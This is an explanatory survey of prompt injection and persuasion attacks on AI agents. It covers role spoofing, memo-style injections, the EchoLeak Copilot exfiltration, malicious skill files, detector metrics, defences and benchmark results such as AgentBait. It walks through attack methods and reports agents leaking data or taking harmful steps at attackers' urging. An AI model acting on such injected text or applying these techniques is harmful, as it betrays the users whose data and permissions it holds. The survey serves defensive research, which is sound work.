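# Prompt injection and social engineering against AI agents, and the pattern libraries built to detect them

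## How outside text reaches an AI agent's decisions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The attack is most dangerous against AI agents, which are language models that use tools (email, a browser, files, code) over several steps to carry out a user's task. A chatbot that follows an injected instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent may send a file to a stranger.

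Researchers described prompt injection in 2022 and soon showed that it could arrive through web pages and documents as well as the chat box. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build injected text, collects the record since then. OWASP, a software security organisation, has put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for language-model applications in every edition since 2023. One scan of 1.2 billion web addresses found more than 12,000 injections. Google counted a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web from November 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both said that the problem can be contained but, in practice, not solved.

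Defenders therefore put much of their effort into catching attacks as they happen. Some compare incoming text with a pattern library, a maintained collection of descriptions of known attacks. Others build detectors that classify text by its meaning, or check whether each of the agent's actions fits the task the user set.

### An inbox with one bad message

The developer of an email assistant, for example, uses a standing instruction called the system prompt to tell the model that it helps one user with her mail. The developer also connects tools that search the mailbox, open files and send messages. The user then asks for a summary of her inbox.

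The program around the model, usually called the harness, joins the system prompt and the user's message into one text and passes it to the model. The model cannot access the mailbox directly, so it writes a request for the search tool in a format the harness recognises. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, which now contains the system prompt, the user's message and, say, twelve emails. Eleven are ordinary, but the twelfth is from a stranger and includes a sentence asking for the notes of last week's meeting to be sent to an address outside the company.

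The harness now calls the model again. If the model writes a summary, the task is over, and a good summary might mention that a stranger asked for the notes. If the model instead writes a request to find the notes, the harness runs it, and at the next step the model can call the mail tool to send them. In that case, the model chose the wrong action, but every tool worked as designed and used the user's own permissions.

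*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes nearly the same case and lists three conditions for the theft: the agent reads mail from unknown senders, it can access private messages, and it can send mail out. Removing any one of these stops this attack but also makes the assistant less useful.

Damianakis and Psounis give the standard notation for a model's context, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data. The data consists of retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, messages from other agents and stored memories. The model should follow s and u and treat d, which includes all twelve emails, as material to work on.

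Those three labels are clear in the harness, but the model receives one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the markers that separate the parts are tokens too. The model has learned in training to give the markers weight, but it has no separate input for instructions, and any part of the sequence can influence what it writes next. The model needs to be influenced by its data to be useful. A summary has to depend on the emails, and a user who asks an agent to follow a setup guide wants it to take directions from a document. Developers therefore cannot simply train a model to ignore every imperative sentence in its data. The measurements that Damianakis and Psounis cite show that widely used models do not reliably keep instructions and data apart.

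An attacker who types the text into the user's message, u, carries out a direct injection. One who plants it in the data, d, carries out an indirect injection, as the stranger does here. In both cases the attacker is looking for a text x that makes the following probability as high as possible:

Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]

R is the model's response with x in its context, O is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether R achieves O. The formula uses a probability because models generate text partly at random, so the same email can fail on one run and succeed on the next.

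Definitions of prompt injection vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. The twelfth email counts as prompt injection under either definition.

### Who outranks whom

If the model reads everything as one stream, it needs some way to decide whose instructions count. AI companies have responded with rankings. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several vendors' documents in six tiers:

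| Authority | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | The system prompt of the platform or provider |
| High | The developer's prompt and most descriptions of tools |
| Medium | The user's messages and settings |
| Low or none | The model's own earlier replies and working notes |
| None | Tool results, web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files, other agents' messages, automatically saved memories, text quoted inside a user's message |

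By default, text from a lower tier of the ranking must not override an instruction from a higher one, however authoritative it sounds. The stranger's email has no authority, even if it bears the chief executive's signature or the user pastes it as a quotation into her own request.

The table is a summary, not a standard, and vendors disagree on some points, such as how to treat the model's own earlier replies. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open specification for connecting models to tools, tool descriptions are untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The core of the scheme has been stable, though. OpenAI publishes its version in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The first edition, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already classed instructions inside attachments, quoted text and tool outputs as information rather than orders.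 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026 and, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, kept an updated "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

The ranking gives less protection than the word "must" suggests. It describes what the companies train their models to do, but training is imperfect, and no code stops a model from acting on tier-six text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for the Claude models, says that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

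A user can give a document authority it would not otherwise have. OpenAI warns against broad requests, such as telling an agent to review one's email and take whatever action is needed. Suppose a stranger's email asks the agent to send the user's notes to an outsider. Sending them is clearly outside the task if the user asked only for a summary, but it might be part of the task if she asked the agent to deal with her mail. A detector that sees only the email cannot distinguish the two cases, because the email is the same in both.

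### Prompt injection is not jailbreaking

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training to get content that the model's maker trained it to refuse. A prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Some attacks are both, but Damianakis and Psounis give examples that are only one or the other. Text that makes a company's support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, since it breaks only the company's own rules. The "grandma" exploit, a well-known role-play appeal for forbidden content, is only a jailbreak when someone sends it to a model without a system prompt, because there is no instruction for it to override.

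The email case is purely an injection. People ask assistants to forward meeting notes every day, and whether the request is harmful depends on who is asking. Training a model to recognise dangerous content helps very little here, so a model's record of refusing harmful requests is weak evidence of how it will handle instructions that arrive by email. Test sets do not always separate injections from jailbreaks. Of the 24 attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis took from one benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, 20 were jailbreaks.

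### The "reasoning layer"

Writers on agent security sometimes say that an attack targets an agent's reasoning layer, meaning the stage at which the model considers what it has read and chooses an action, as distinct from the code and permissions around it. The distinction is useful, but an engineer could not inspect this layer as a separate component, because the same network processes an incoming email and produces the next action. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, but that reasoning is also text in the context, produced after the email and influenced by it.

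Some protections depend on the model's judgement, and others do not. The Frontier Model Forum recommends controls outside what it calls the reasoning loop, such as a list of approved recipients for outgoing mail, which applies no matter what the outside text contains.

*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts hostile content on web pages and in other digital resources into six types, according to what it targets. Content injection traps target perception by hiding commands where software reads them and people do not look. Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning, cognitive state traps corrupt memory and learning, and behavioural control traps directly target the agent's actions. Systemic traps exploit the way many agents react to the same signal, and human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to mislead the person supervising it. The paper acknowledges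 that the types overlap. The stranger's email is closest to behavioural control, but it would also be content injection if he hid his sentence in the message's formatting code.

Semantic manipulation is the type that bears most on the reasoning layer. Franklin and colleagues define it as corrupting an agent's reasoning "without issuing overt commands", and they describe three forms:

- slanted wording and framing, which tilt the conclusion the agent draws from its sources;
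- text designed to satisfy the checking systems that review an agent's output;
- stories about a model's personality that circulate online until the model retrieves them and begins to act accordingly.

The definition does not quite fit the second form, which the paper describes as malicious instructions in an innocent-looking wrapper, because instructions are commands. It fits the first form well. In the studies that Franklin and colleagues cite, shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries on the same budget after reading anxiety-inducing stories, and models judged identical texts differently when the researchers changed the author's name. These results show that framing shifts a model's judgement, but they do not show that an attacker can use framing alone to bring about a particular action, such as sending a file.

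The usual idea of prompt injection leaves out text that misleads an agent without instructing it. For example, a supplier could send an email that contains no instruction but is worded so that the assistant's summary reports a disputed invoice as settled. Damianakis and Psounis define every injection as giving an instruction, so their definition excludes this email, and a rule that looks for commands would miss it.

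It is hard to say how mature these threats are. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as saying that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop types "more theoretical". A later benchmark, *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), tests four of the six types, but it represents semantic manipulation only by the personality stories. It has no separate category for slanted wording, whose effect has the most evidence behind it.

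### Six decisions and six ways to interfere

Damianakis and Psounis instead sort attacks by how the attacker constructed the text, partly because nobody can list or test every possible text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 texts of 50 tokens. If working attacks rely on a small number of methods, a defender can at least ask whether their defenses cover each one.

To find the methods they hold the attacker's request fixed (send the notes to the outside address) and ask what else in the text could change to make the model comply. They drew on how developers train and prompt models, on how models imitate human writing, and on the published attacks. The result is a taxonomy called PIAtlas. It describes the handling of an instruction as six decisions, each of which depends on one part of the text, and it assigns one class of technique to each:

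| The model's decision | Class of technique | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the text | Obfuscation | Its form, so that filters miss a meaning the model still recovers |
| Attributes it to a source | Structural spoofing | Its format, so that it seems to come from a trusted channel |
| Recognises an instruction and ranks it against others | Instruction manipulation | The command itself and how it relates to earlier ones |
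| Weighs the reasons to comply | Social engineering | The reason on offer, such as authority or urgency |
| Judges the request in its situation | Scenario framing | The role or world in which the model takes itself to be acting |
| Chooses the form of its response | Output coercion | The shape of the reply, so that it leaves no room to refuse |

The paper calls the six decisions a "simplified model of its behavior, not of its architecture". Nobody has found six corresponding steps inside a network. The classes apply to pieces of a text rather than to whole attacks, and most real attacks combine several classes.

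"Social engineering" usually means getting someone to comply by deception or persuasion rather than by breaking software, and OpenAI calls all prompt injection a type of social engineering. Here the term has the narrower sense used in PIAtlas, which covers only reasons given in prose. A sentence claiming that the request comes from the boss is social engineering, while the same claim made through a counterfeit system label is structural spoofing. The two call for different defences. A developer can mark off or strip out suspicious formatting, but someone has to check the sentence about the boss outside the text, by finding out whether the boss really made the request.

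Damianakis and Psounis call their choice of six classes a heuristic and say that other counts would be possible. Merging social engineering with scenario framing, for example, would still make sense. Their best evidence for the six is a comparison with 44 earlier classification schemes containing 1,488 categories. Of these, 779 matched at least one of the six classes, the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the delivery route, and none required a seventh class. However, the two researchers did the matching themselves, and earlier schemes can only contain attacks that somebody had already noticed.

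The labelling has a similar limit. A language model assigned classes to 8,663 attack texts. The first author, who helped design the classes, labelled a sample of 300 without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels agreed closely, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false labels) of 0.97 out of 1. It is not yet known whether two people who did not help design the classes would agree as closely.

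PIAtlas also deliberately leaves out delivery, which covers where a text sits, which channel carries it and whether a human reader can see it. In many publicly disclosed incidents, the clever part of the attack was its delivery.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Claims about detectors rest on four measures. To see how they relate, suppose 1,000 emails arrive, of which 20 carry an injection and 980 are harmless. A detector flags 16 of the attacks and 49 of the harmless emails.

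- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless inputs that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of its alerts that are real attacks: 16 of 65, or about 25%.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If the assistant would act on 5 of the 20 injections with no detector in place, the rate is 25%.

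Three of every four alerts here are false, even though the false positive rate is only 5%, because attacks are rare. On a test set where 200 of the 1,000 emails are attacks, the same detector flags 160 attacks and 40 harmless messages, for a precision of 80%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how common attacks were in the test.

Recall also doesn't determine how much safer the agent becomes. The detector in the example misses four attacks. If three of those are among the five that work on the assistant, the attack success rate falls only from 25% to 15%, even though the detector catches 80% of the attacks. This can easily happen, since an attack that is good at deceiving a model may also be good at evading a filter.

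Attack success rate also depends on what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt. Franklin and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark of web agents in which simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's full goal far less often. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the success rate per attempt from the share of tasks that an attacker breaks at least once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Resending a failed message may achieve nothing, and an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 64%.

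## Instructions disguised as ordinary documents

The stranger in the first example asked openly for the meeting notes, and a careful model could notice that an outsider was asking. Attackers improve their odds by making the request look like something that belongs in the agent's work. Published attacks do this in four main ways:

- The text copies the format of the system's own messages or tool results, so the model mistakes who wrote it.
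- The text poses as a memo, a policy or a routine procedure, and the attacker's step looks like part of the job.
- The text seems to address the human reader, which leaves a filter with no command to an AI to find.
- The text sits in a file that agents load as instructions by design, such as a skill file or a tool description.

### Copying the system's format

The harness starts each message with a special token, which has its own entry in the model's vocabulary, followed by a word for the role: user, assistant or tool. An outsider cannot insert a special token, because if an email contains the characters that spell one, the software breaks them into ordinary text. A model could therefore find the true source of any passage by looking back to the last special token and reading the role next to it.

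*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that current models do not reliably do this. Models also go by the style and meaning of a passage, and by anything that resembles a message boundary. In ordinary training data all these cues agree, so a model can score almost perfectly without learning which one to trust.

The researchers gave each model a set of malicious tasks twice, once in a real user message and once inside a tool result that imitated a user message. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks from the real message and 29.7% from the imitation, and GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted best, with 34.8% and 22.0%. Most models therefore obeyed the disguised instructions about as often as a real user's, but the disguise did not make them do things they would refuse a user. In a second test, with everyday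 tasks such as forwarding an email, the imitation worked more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it worked 72.5% of the time. The researchers let the injected text through unaltered, and a tool that strips out imitation markers would make the attack harder.

Success rates were much lower in a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The rates ranged from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). But they include every entrant's failed experiments, and a success usually required both a harmful action and a final reply that concealed it. Faked syntax was still among the three most successful strategies against both the GPT and the Claude models.

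Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied open models to find out why prompt injection works. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect which role the model assigns to each token. In one model, text placed in a user message but written in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as 85% reasoning and 2% user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and 70% where they measured the most. That result alone is a correlation, but the researchers also rewrote forged reasoning to remove its characteristic style while keeping the argument, and success fell from 61% to 10%.

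### Memos, policies and procedures

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reproduces an email used in an attack on ChatGPT that outside security researchers reported in 2025. The sender posed as a colleague following up on a company restructuring. Most of the message covered routine tasks such as finalising job descriptions and checking budgets. Among these, the sender asked for an employee's name and address, claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to process such records, and directed the assistant to submit the details to a supposed compliance system.

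In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the assistant to check every source that might have information about her process for new employees. OpenAI warns against requests this broad. The 50% rate applies to this email combined with this prompt, and a narrower request might have lowered it. OpenAI adds that filters on incoming text do not usually catch attacks this well developed, and it uses a later check, Safe Url, to look for sensitive information being sent to a third party.

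The restructuring email contained a command, but some memos work without one. In an example from *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a buyer in a dispute submits evidence that cites a false refund policy. The agent continues to resolve the dispute, as its user wants, but pays out too much. The researchers therefore count content as an indirect injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. Under this definition, the supplier's email that made a disputed invoice look settled is an injection, although it gives no instruction.

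The benchmark has 90 cases in which the user's request specifies the source that should settle the question. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time across five models. Limiting which tools the agent may use only reduced this to 15.4%, because the agent usually called the correct tools and only the values were wrong.

Success rates were much higher in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of models that write compliance paperwork from technical documents. Injections succeeded 57.0% of the time on average when placed in the source document, and 73.2% when added to the prompt. The most successful attacks falsified the content of the paperwork. Attempts to override the model's instructions were the least successful, at 37% when placed in the document. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so the gap between 17% and 57% is weak evidence of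 which setting is more dangerous. In both studies, though, attacks that corrupted the work succeeded more often than attacks that tried to redirect it. Zhang and colleagues found that tampering with the decision rules, the available actions or the recorded state of a case succeeded more often, on average, than tampering with the agent's objective.

### EchoLeak, an email written to its reader

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, by sending one email. The victim did not have to open the email or click anything. Aim Security named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

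*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of the attack. When a user asks Copilot a question, it searches her mailbox, files and chats and adds to the model's context whatever seems relevant. The attack email posed as a set of guides to staff matters such as onboarding and leave. Its instructions seemed meant for the employee who received it, and it never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot.

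Microsoft had a classifier to stop prompt injections before they reached the model, but the email passed it. This is understandable, since companies send their staff instructions all day and a filter that blocked every such message would be useless. Once the email was in the context, the model carried out the instructions itself. It put sensitive information into its answer in a form that exploited gaps in Copilot's controls on links and images, so the information left the company when the answer appeared on screen. A compliance pretext in the email also kept Copilot from citing the email as a source.

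The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, fetched documents and details such as the names of the user and her organisation. Ravia argues that the best warning sign was that an email from outside the company directed the model to private material inside it, which he calls an "LLM scope violation". Detecting this would not require judging whether the message sounded like an attack.

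The repair took about five months. Microsoft first attempted a fix in April and found related problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published the details on June 11. Nobody has reported a real attack that used the flaw. *EchoLeak* describes changes that strip certain links and images from incoming mail, and cites reports of a new option to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These measures block this route but do not train the model to recognise whom an instruction is for. Microsoft has since disclosed and fixed another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, which also let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network.

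Damianakis and Psounis classify the EchoLeak email as instruction manipulation combined with social engineering. It contained no counterfeit system message at all.

### Skill files and tool descriptions

A skill is a package that teaches an agent a specialised job, such as deploying a website. It usually combines a page of plain-language instructions with scripts and settings, and the agent loads it when a task calls for it. Tool descriptions influence agents in a similar way on a smaller scale, because the model reads them to decide which tool to use. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) reports that descriptions written for the study led agents to choose a malicious tool over a harmless one, with a success rate of up to 92.13% on GPT-5.

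An attacker who gets a skill installed does not have to fake authority, since the agent is supposed to follow the skill's instructions. The attacker only has to lie about the skill's purpose. Malicious skills are hard to spot because legitimate ones may also need to download software, read a password or contact an outside server.

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can tell malicious skills from benign ones. They collected 400 malicious and 300 benign skills from public sources, used 560 of them to develop and tune the detectors, and kept 140 for the final test. They compared existing scanners, some of which use rules to flag suspicious text and code, with their own system, which runs each skill in a sandbox (an isolated computer where it can do no damage) and records what the skill does or tries to do. A language model then evaluates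 that record together with the skill's text and any rule matches.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
| YARA | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 |
| New system, skill text only | 54 | 21 |
| New system, text and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| New system, text and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
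| New system, all three | 68 | 5 |

The bottom four rows are the most informative because the reasoning system is the same in each and only the evidence it receives differs. A language model that read only the skill missed 26 of the 80 malicious ones. With the sandbox record, misses fell to 17 and false alarms fell from 21 to 5. Watching what a skill did was more useful than reading it more closely, as one would expect if the text is written to hide the skill's purpose.

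The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less controlled because Cisco's ran with a much smaller language model. Both systems caught 68 malicious skills, but the drop from 40 false alarms to 5 may be due as much to the model as to the design. The researchers also took 200 of the 300 benign skills from a public list without checking them for safety, so some of the "false alarms" could be correct.

Malicious skills also made up 57% of the test set, far more than one would hope to find in a real skill library. If 10 of 1,000 skills in a library were malicious, the full system would catch eight or nine of them at the measured rates and flag about 82 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten alerts would be false. But a reviewer would have only about 90 skills to read instead of 1,000.

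### Marking and separating untrusted text

The most direct defence is to tell the model which text came from outside. *RAISED* (2026) describes delimiting, one of its comparison methods, in which the harness wraps every tool result in a pair of markers. The system prompt explains the markers and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. Delimiting is the simplest kind of spotlighting, a family of methods that also includes tagging the outside text or encoding it so that it looks unlike anything the user would write. These methods need no new training.

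With structured queries, the developer goes further, putting the instruction and the data in separate slots and training the model to act only on the instruction. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a recent version, in which outside text arrives in a data block that the model has been trained to read but not to follow as instructions.

All these methods give the model information about where text came from. Faked structure corrupts that information, so a reliable marker addresses the problem directly. But a plausible memo can mislead the model even when its source is labelled accurately. The restructuring email could work even if ChatGPT knew it was not from its user, because she had asked ChatGPT to learn a procedure from her emails and the attacker supplied one. A rule against following instructions in emails might stop the final step, if the model recognises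 that step as an instruction to itself. The rule would not cover the false refund policy, because it reads as a statement of fact.

Edelman and colleagues built a detector with the same limitation. The harness always has a record of each passage's true source, so they used probes to read which source the model attributes the passage to, and flagged any mismatch. The method outperformed the other probe-based detectors in their comparison while keeping false positives at or below 1%. However, it can detect only impersonation, because an honestly labelled memo creates no mismatch.

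Labels can have a large effect when the request is suspicious. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) had one agent send another a request to install a program that would send out private files. A strongly worded warning that the message was untrusted reduced the share of runs in which the model failed to refuse by 56 to 61 percentage points. A weak warning had a quarter to a half of that effect. When the attacker added a line claiming that the message came from the local user, the strong warning still helped overall, but less. Memory had a larger effect than any label. A stored record of earlier success with such a task made the model more likely to comply, and a record of failure made it less likely. Han tested a single, openly dangerous attack. The warning gave the model one more reason to refuse a request it might already doubt, and the model would have much less reason to doubt a request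 that looked routine.

Broader testing supports using warnings as one layer of defence. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models. Strengthening the model's instructions was the most effective single defence tested, although its effect on ordinary work varied by model.

Training a model to keep sources apart has so far given only narrow protection. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist faked markers and another to resist text that merely sounded like a different speaker. Each copy did very well on new examples of the disguise it was trained on. The copy trained on faked markers did not improve against misleading style. The other improved slightly against a few faked markers, reaching at most 36.2% accuracy, but did not improve against imitations of the model's native format. A developer who trains against one disguise therefore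 has to test the others separately.

Reddy and Gujral argue that strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Outside mail would be wrapped in tags, and Copilot would have a standing instruction never to execute commands found inside them. This might have worked, but the model would still have had to recognise that steps written for an employee were commands it should not carry out. Keeping outside mail out of the context whenever Copilot handles internal files would have worked without any judgement by the model. However, Copilot could then no longer answer questions that need both, such as whether a customer's complaint matches the signed contract.

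## False authority and other invented reasons to comply

An attacker can give the agent a reason to comply without changing the format of the message. The stranger who wants the meeting notes might claim to be acting for the chief executive, or write that the notes are due within the hour.

### Principles of persuasion

Most tests of such attacks take their categories from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied why people agree to requests. His list now has seven principles. People defer to apparent experts and officials (authority), hurry when time or supply seems short (scarcity, or urgency) and do what others seem to be doing (social proof). They return favours (reciprocity) and try to act in line with what they have already agreed to (commitment, or consistency). They also comply more readily with people they like (liking) and with members of their own group (unity). Security researchers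 adapt the list. They often use a promised reward in place of reciprocity, and sometimes treat any request that looks like the next step of work already under way as commitment.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* that these tactics work on software because of how models are trained. Models learn from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their word, and then from human raters who reward polite, cooperative answers. They could pick up these social habits along with the language. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) add in *When Bots Take the Bait* that training text leans heavily on encyclopaedias, official documents and mainstream news, which could teach a model to rely on whatever sounds official. Both accounts are plausible, but neither team tested its account by changing how a model was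 trained.

### AgentBait

In January 2026, Wu and colleagues published a study of an attack they call AgentBait. It targets web agents, which read pages and then click and type in a browser. The researchers ran five open-source frameworks (the software that connects a model to a browser) on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They built pages for five everyday tasks: shopping, applying for work, planning travel, filling in surveys and answering email.

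Each page combined one of five inducements with one of four harmful objectives: getting the agent to grant a permission the task did not need, download an untrusted file, disclose personal details, or disclose sensitive data such as a card number. Each of the 20 combinations had five versions in each of five settings, making 500 tasks. An attack counted as successful if the agent's action log contained the harmful step.

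On average, 67.5% of attacks succeeded. The rate varied little between frameworks, from 62.6% for Skyvern-AI to 72.0% for LiteWebAgent. General warnings did not help much. SeeAct's prompt included an instruction to stop when an action would be harmful, but 65.6% of attacks on SeeAct still succeeded.

| Inducement | Average success rate | Lowest and highest framework |
|---|---|---|
| A step that seems to fit the task | 76.0% | 73% to 79% |
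| A trusted entity, such as a bank or a known contact | 75.8% | 68% to 85% |
| A reward | 69.8% | 54% to 78% |
| Social proof | 65.2% | 60% to 73% |
| Urgency | 62.6% | 43% to 83% |

The average for urgency combines very different rates for Skyvern-AI (43%) and Browser Use (83%), although both ran the same model. Steps that seemed to fit the task worked about equally well against every agent.

The attacker's objective made more difference than the reason given for complying. Agents granted needless permissions in 80.9% of attempts but disclosed sensitive data in 56.4%. Agents explicitly refused in 72.4% of the failed attacks, most often in attacks seeking sensitive data. GPT-4o's safety training seems to have covered requests for card numbers better than requests for camera access.

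Each task had five versions, which differed in what the agent knew and what its user wanted. In some versions, the prompt contained a fact that exposed the lie, such as the real web address of a bank that the attacker was imitating. Agents often failed to use these facts, so including them barely reduced the attacks' success rate. When the harmful step plainly conflicted with the user's goal, attacks succeeded 53.4% of the time with such a fact in the prompt and 55.4% without it. When the step seemed compatible with the goal, the rates were 72.4% with the fact and 75.2% without it.

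### How much the reasons added

These rates do not show how much the persuasion contributed, because an agent might take a harmful step without being given a reason. Wu and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that change one part of the setup and keep the rest the same.

Deleting words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the trusted-entity pages reduced attack success by 14.3% on average and by 30.8% on Agent-E. Agent-E's logs contained references to complying with government regulations before the change and to protecting personal information afterwards. Attack success had started at 75.8%, so more than 60% of the attacks still worked without those words.

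The other ablation used a single task, registering the user for a course, with a harmful step at the end of the form. Without any inducement, agents took that step 55.0% of the time. When the page presented it as part of registering for the same course, the rate rose to 78.4%. The rate was 48.4% when the wording named a different course and 65.0% when it called the step optional. The results for each framework are close to multiples of one twelfth, which suggests about 12 runs each, so the smaller differences could be chance. The rise to 78.4% is more convincing because it appeared in all five frameworks.

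The 55.0% matters as much as the rise. More than half the time, these agents needed no invented reason at all.

Wu and colleagues then cloned 26 real websites and added pop-ups that used the two inducements and two objectives with the highest success rates. Success was 12.4% lower than on the simplified pages. The researchers attributed the drop to agents getting lost or crashing on complicated pages. When they excluded those failures, success stayed above 70%, though the test covered only the strongest attacks. A more capable agent would presumably get lost less often.

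GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so AgentBait's figures describe an older generation of agents. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested all seven principles on six models released in 2025. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. The average success rate was 25%, with GPT-5 at 13% and DeepSeek-R1 at 43%. The difference from 67.5% doesn't measure progress alone, because the tasks and the definition of success also changed.

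The two studies differ on which reasons work best. Korgul and colleagues made 540 attempts with each principle, and their counts give success rates of about 32% for social proof, 31% for consistency, 24% for authority and 18% for unity. Social proof had the highest rate in their study but was near the bottom in AgentBait. Details of the page made a larger difference than any principle. In a matched comparison on three models, buttons worked 46% to 66% of the time and links 6% to 9%.

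Across the studies, injections succeeded more often when their wording matched the user's task. When Korgul and colleagues made light edits to match the wording to the task, the average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. They had picked the two most vulnerable tasks and warn against generalising from so small a sample.

### Persuading a model to break its own rules

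Meincke and colleagues studied jailbreaks, a related problem in which a user tries to persuade a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Their study involved no injected text, but it isolates the effect of persuasion better than the agent studies do because each persuasive prompt had a control prompt of similar length and tone.

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason in writing before answering. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. The researchers chose these substances because the models neither always refused nor always complied. The study ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. A language model graded the answers, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Persuasion raised compliance,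 including partial compliance, from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | Compliance with the control prompt | Compliance with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

The order of the rows is not a general ranking. Each principle had its own pair of prompts, which is why the control rates vary so much, and Meincke and colleagues warn that the effects depended heavily on wording. The persuasive version of the commitment prompts also had an extra exchange, not just a changed phrase, because it used the foot-in-the-door technique, in which the model first answers an easier request.

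Newer models seem harder to persuade. In a preliminary study of GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, a gain of 39 points, compared with 16 for the newer models. But GPT-4o mini is smaller and does not reason before answering, and some requests in that study were milder, such as asking the model to insult the user. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

In an interview for *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro said that compliance plummets when newer models detect a tactic. The researchers had to make their prompts subtler to get an effect, so the 16 points partly measure how well they hid the persuasion.

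*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested email agents using 2026 models on 180 phishing emails that contained no fake system messages or open attempts to override instructions. The agents were somewhat better at catching emails that openly claimed authority or urgency, and somewhat worse when the request appeared to continue existing work. The correlations were weak, at most 0.24, but a small follow-up pointed the same way. When the emails were rewritten to use authority and urgency instead of appearing to continue existing work, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every one and complied with none.

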